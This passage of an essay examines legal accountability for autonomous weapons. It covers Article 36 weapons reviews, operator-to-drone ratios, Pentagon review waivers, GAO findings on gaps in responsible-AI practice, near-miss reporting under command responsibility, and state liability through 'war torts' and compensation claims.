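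Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check, before use, whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that states in the UN weapons talks have also affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. If states review only the drone, they could approve it for one operator per drone and miss the danger of assigning 20 drones to one operator. Since Article 36 also covers methods, states could treat a large change in the number of drones per operator as a new method and conduct another review.

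Reviews help only if they take place. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2023 that the Pentagon can waive its senior review of autonomous weapons for urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson had reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. The audit office GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects for a report published in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after its release. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were in early stages, so the figures may improve.

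Command responsibility depends on knowledge, which reports of near misses provide. If operators report five wrong approvals in a month, their commander can no longer say he had no warning. Commanders may prefer not to receive such reports for the same reason, so someone outside the unit should collect them. The Senate's pending defence bill would create a central register. It would also require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility", as Liang notes. The bill does not appear to say how to divide that responsibility between them.

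**State liability.** The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for the harm its autonomous weapons cause, even if no individual is guilty. This approach would work in all four versions of the strike on the van, because nobody would have to prove what the operator or her superior was thinking. It would also give finance ministries a reason to ask how many drones each operator supervises.

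Compensation is hard to collect. In November 2026 an Iranian vice-president said that his country was pursuing legal proceedings over Minab in the United States and four European countries, according to *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. Courts usually give foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war, so the European cases are unlikely to succeed. A state can also pay without a court judgment, as the US military did for families in Iraq and Afghanistan without admitting fault. But such payments do not tell a family who was responsible or why, and Sparrow thinks the relatives are owed that explanation.
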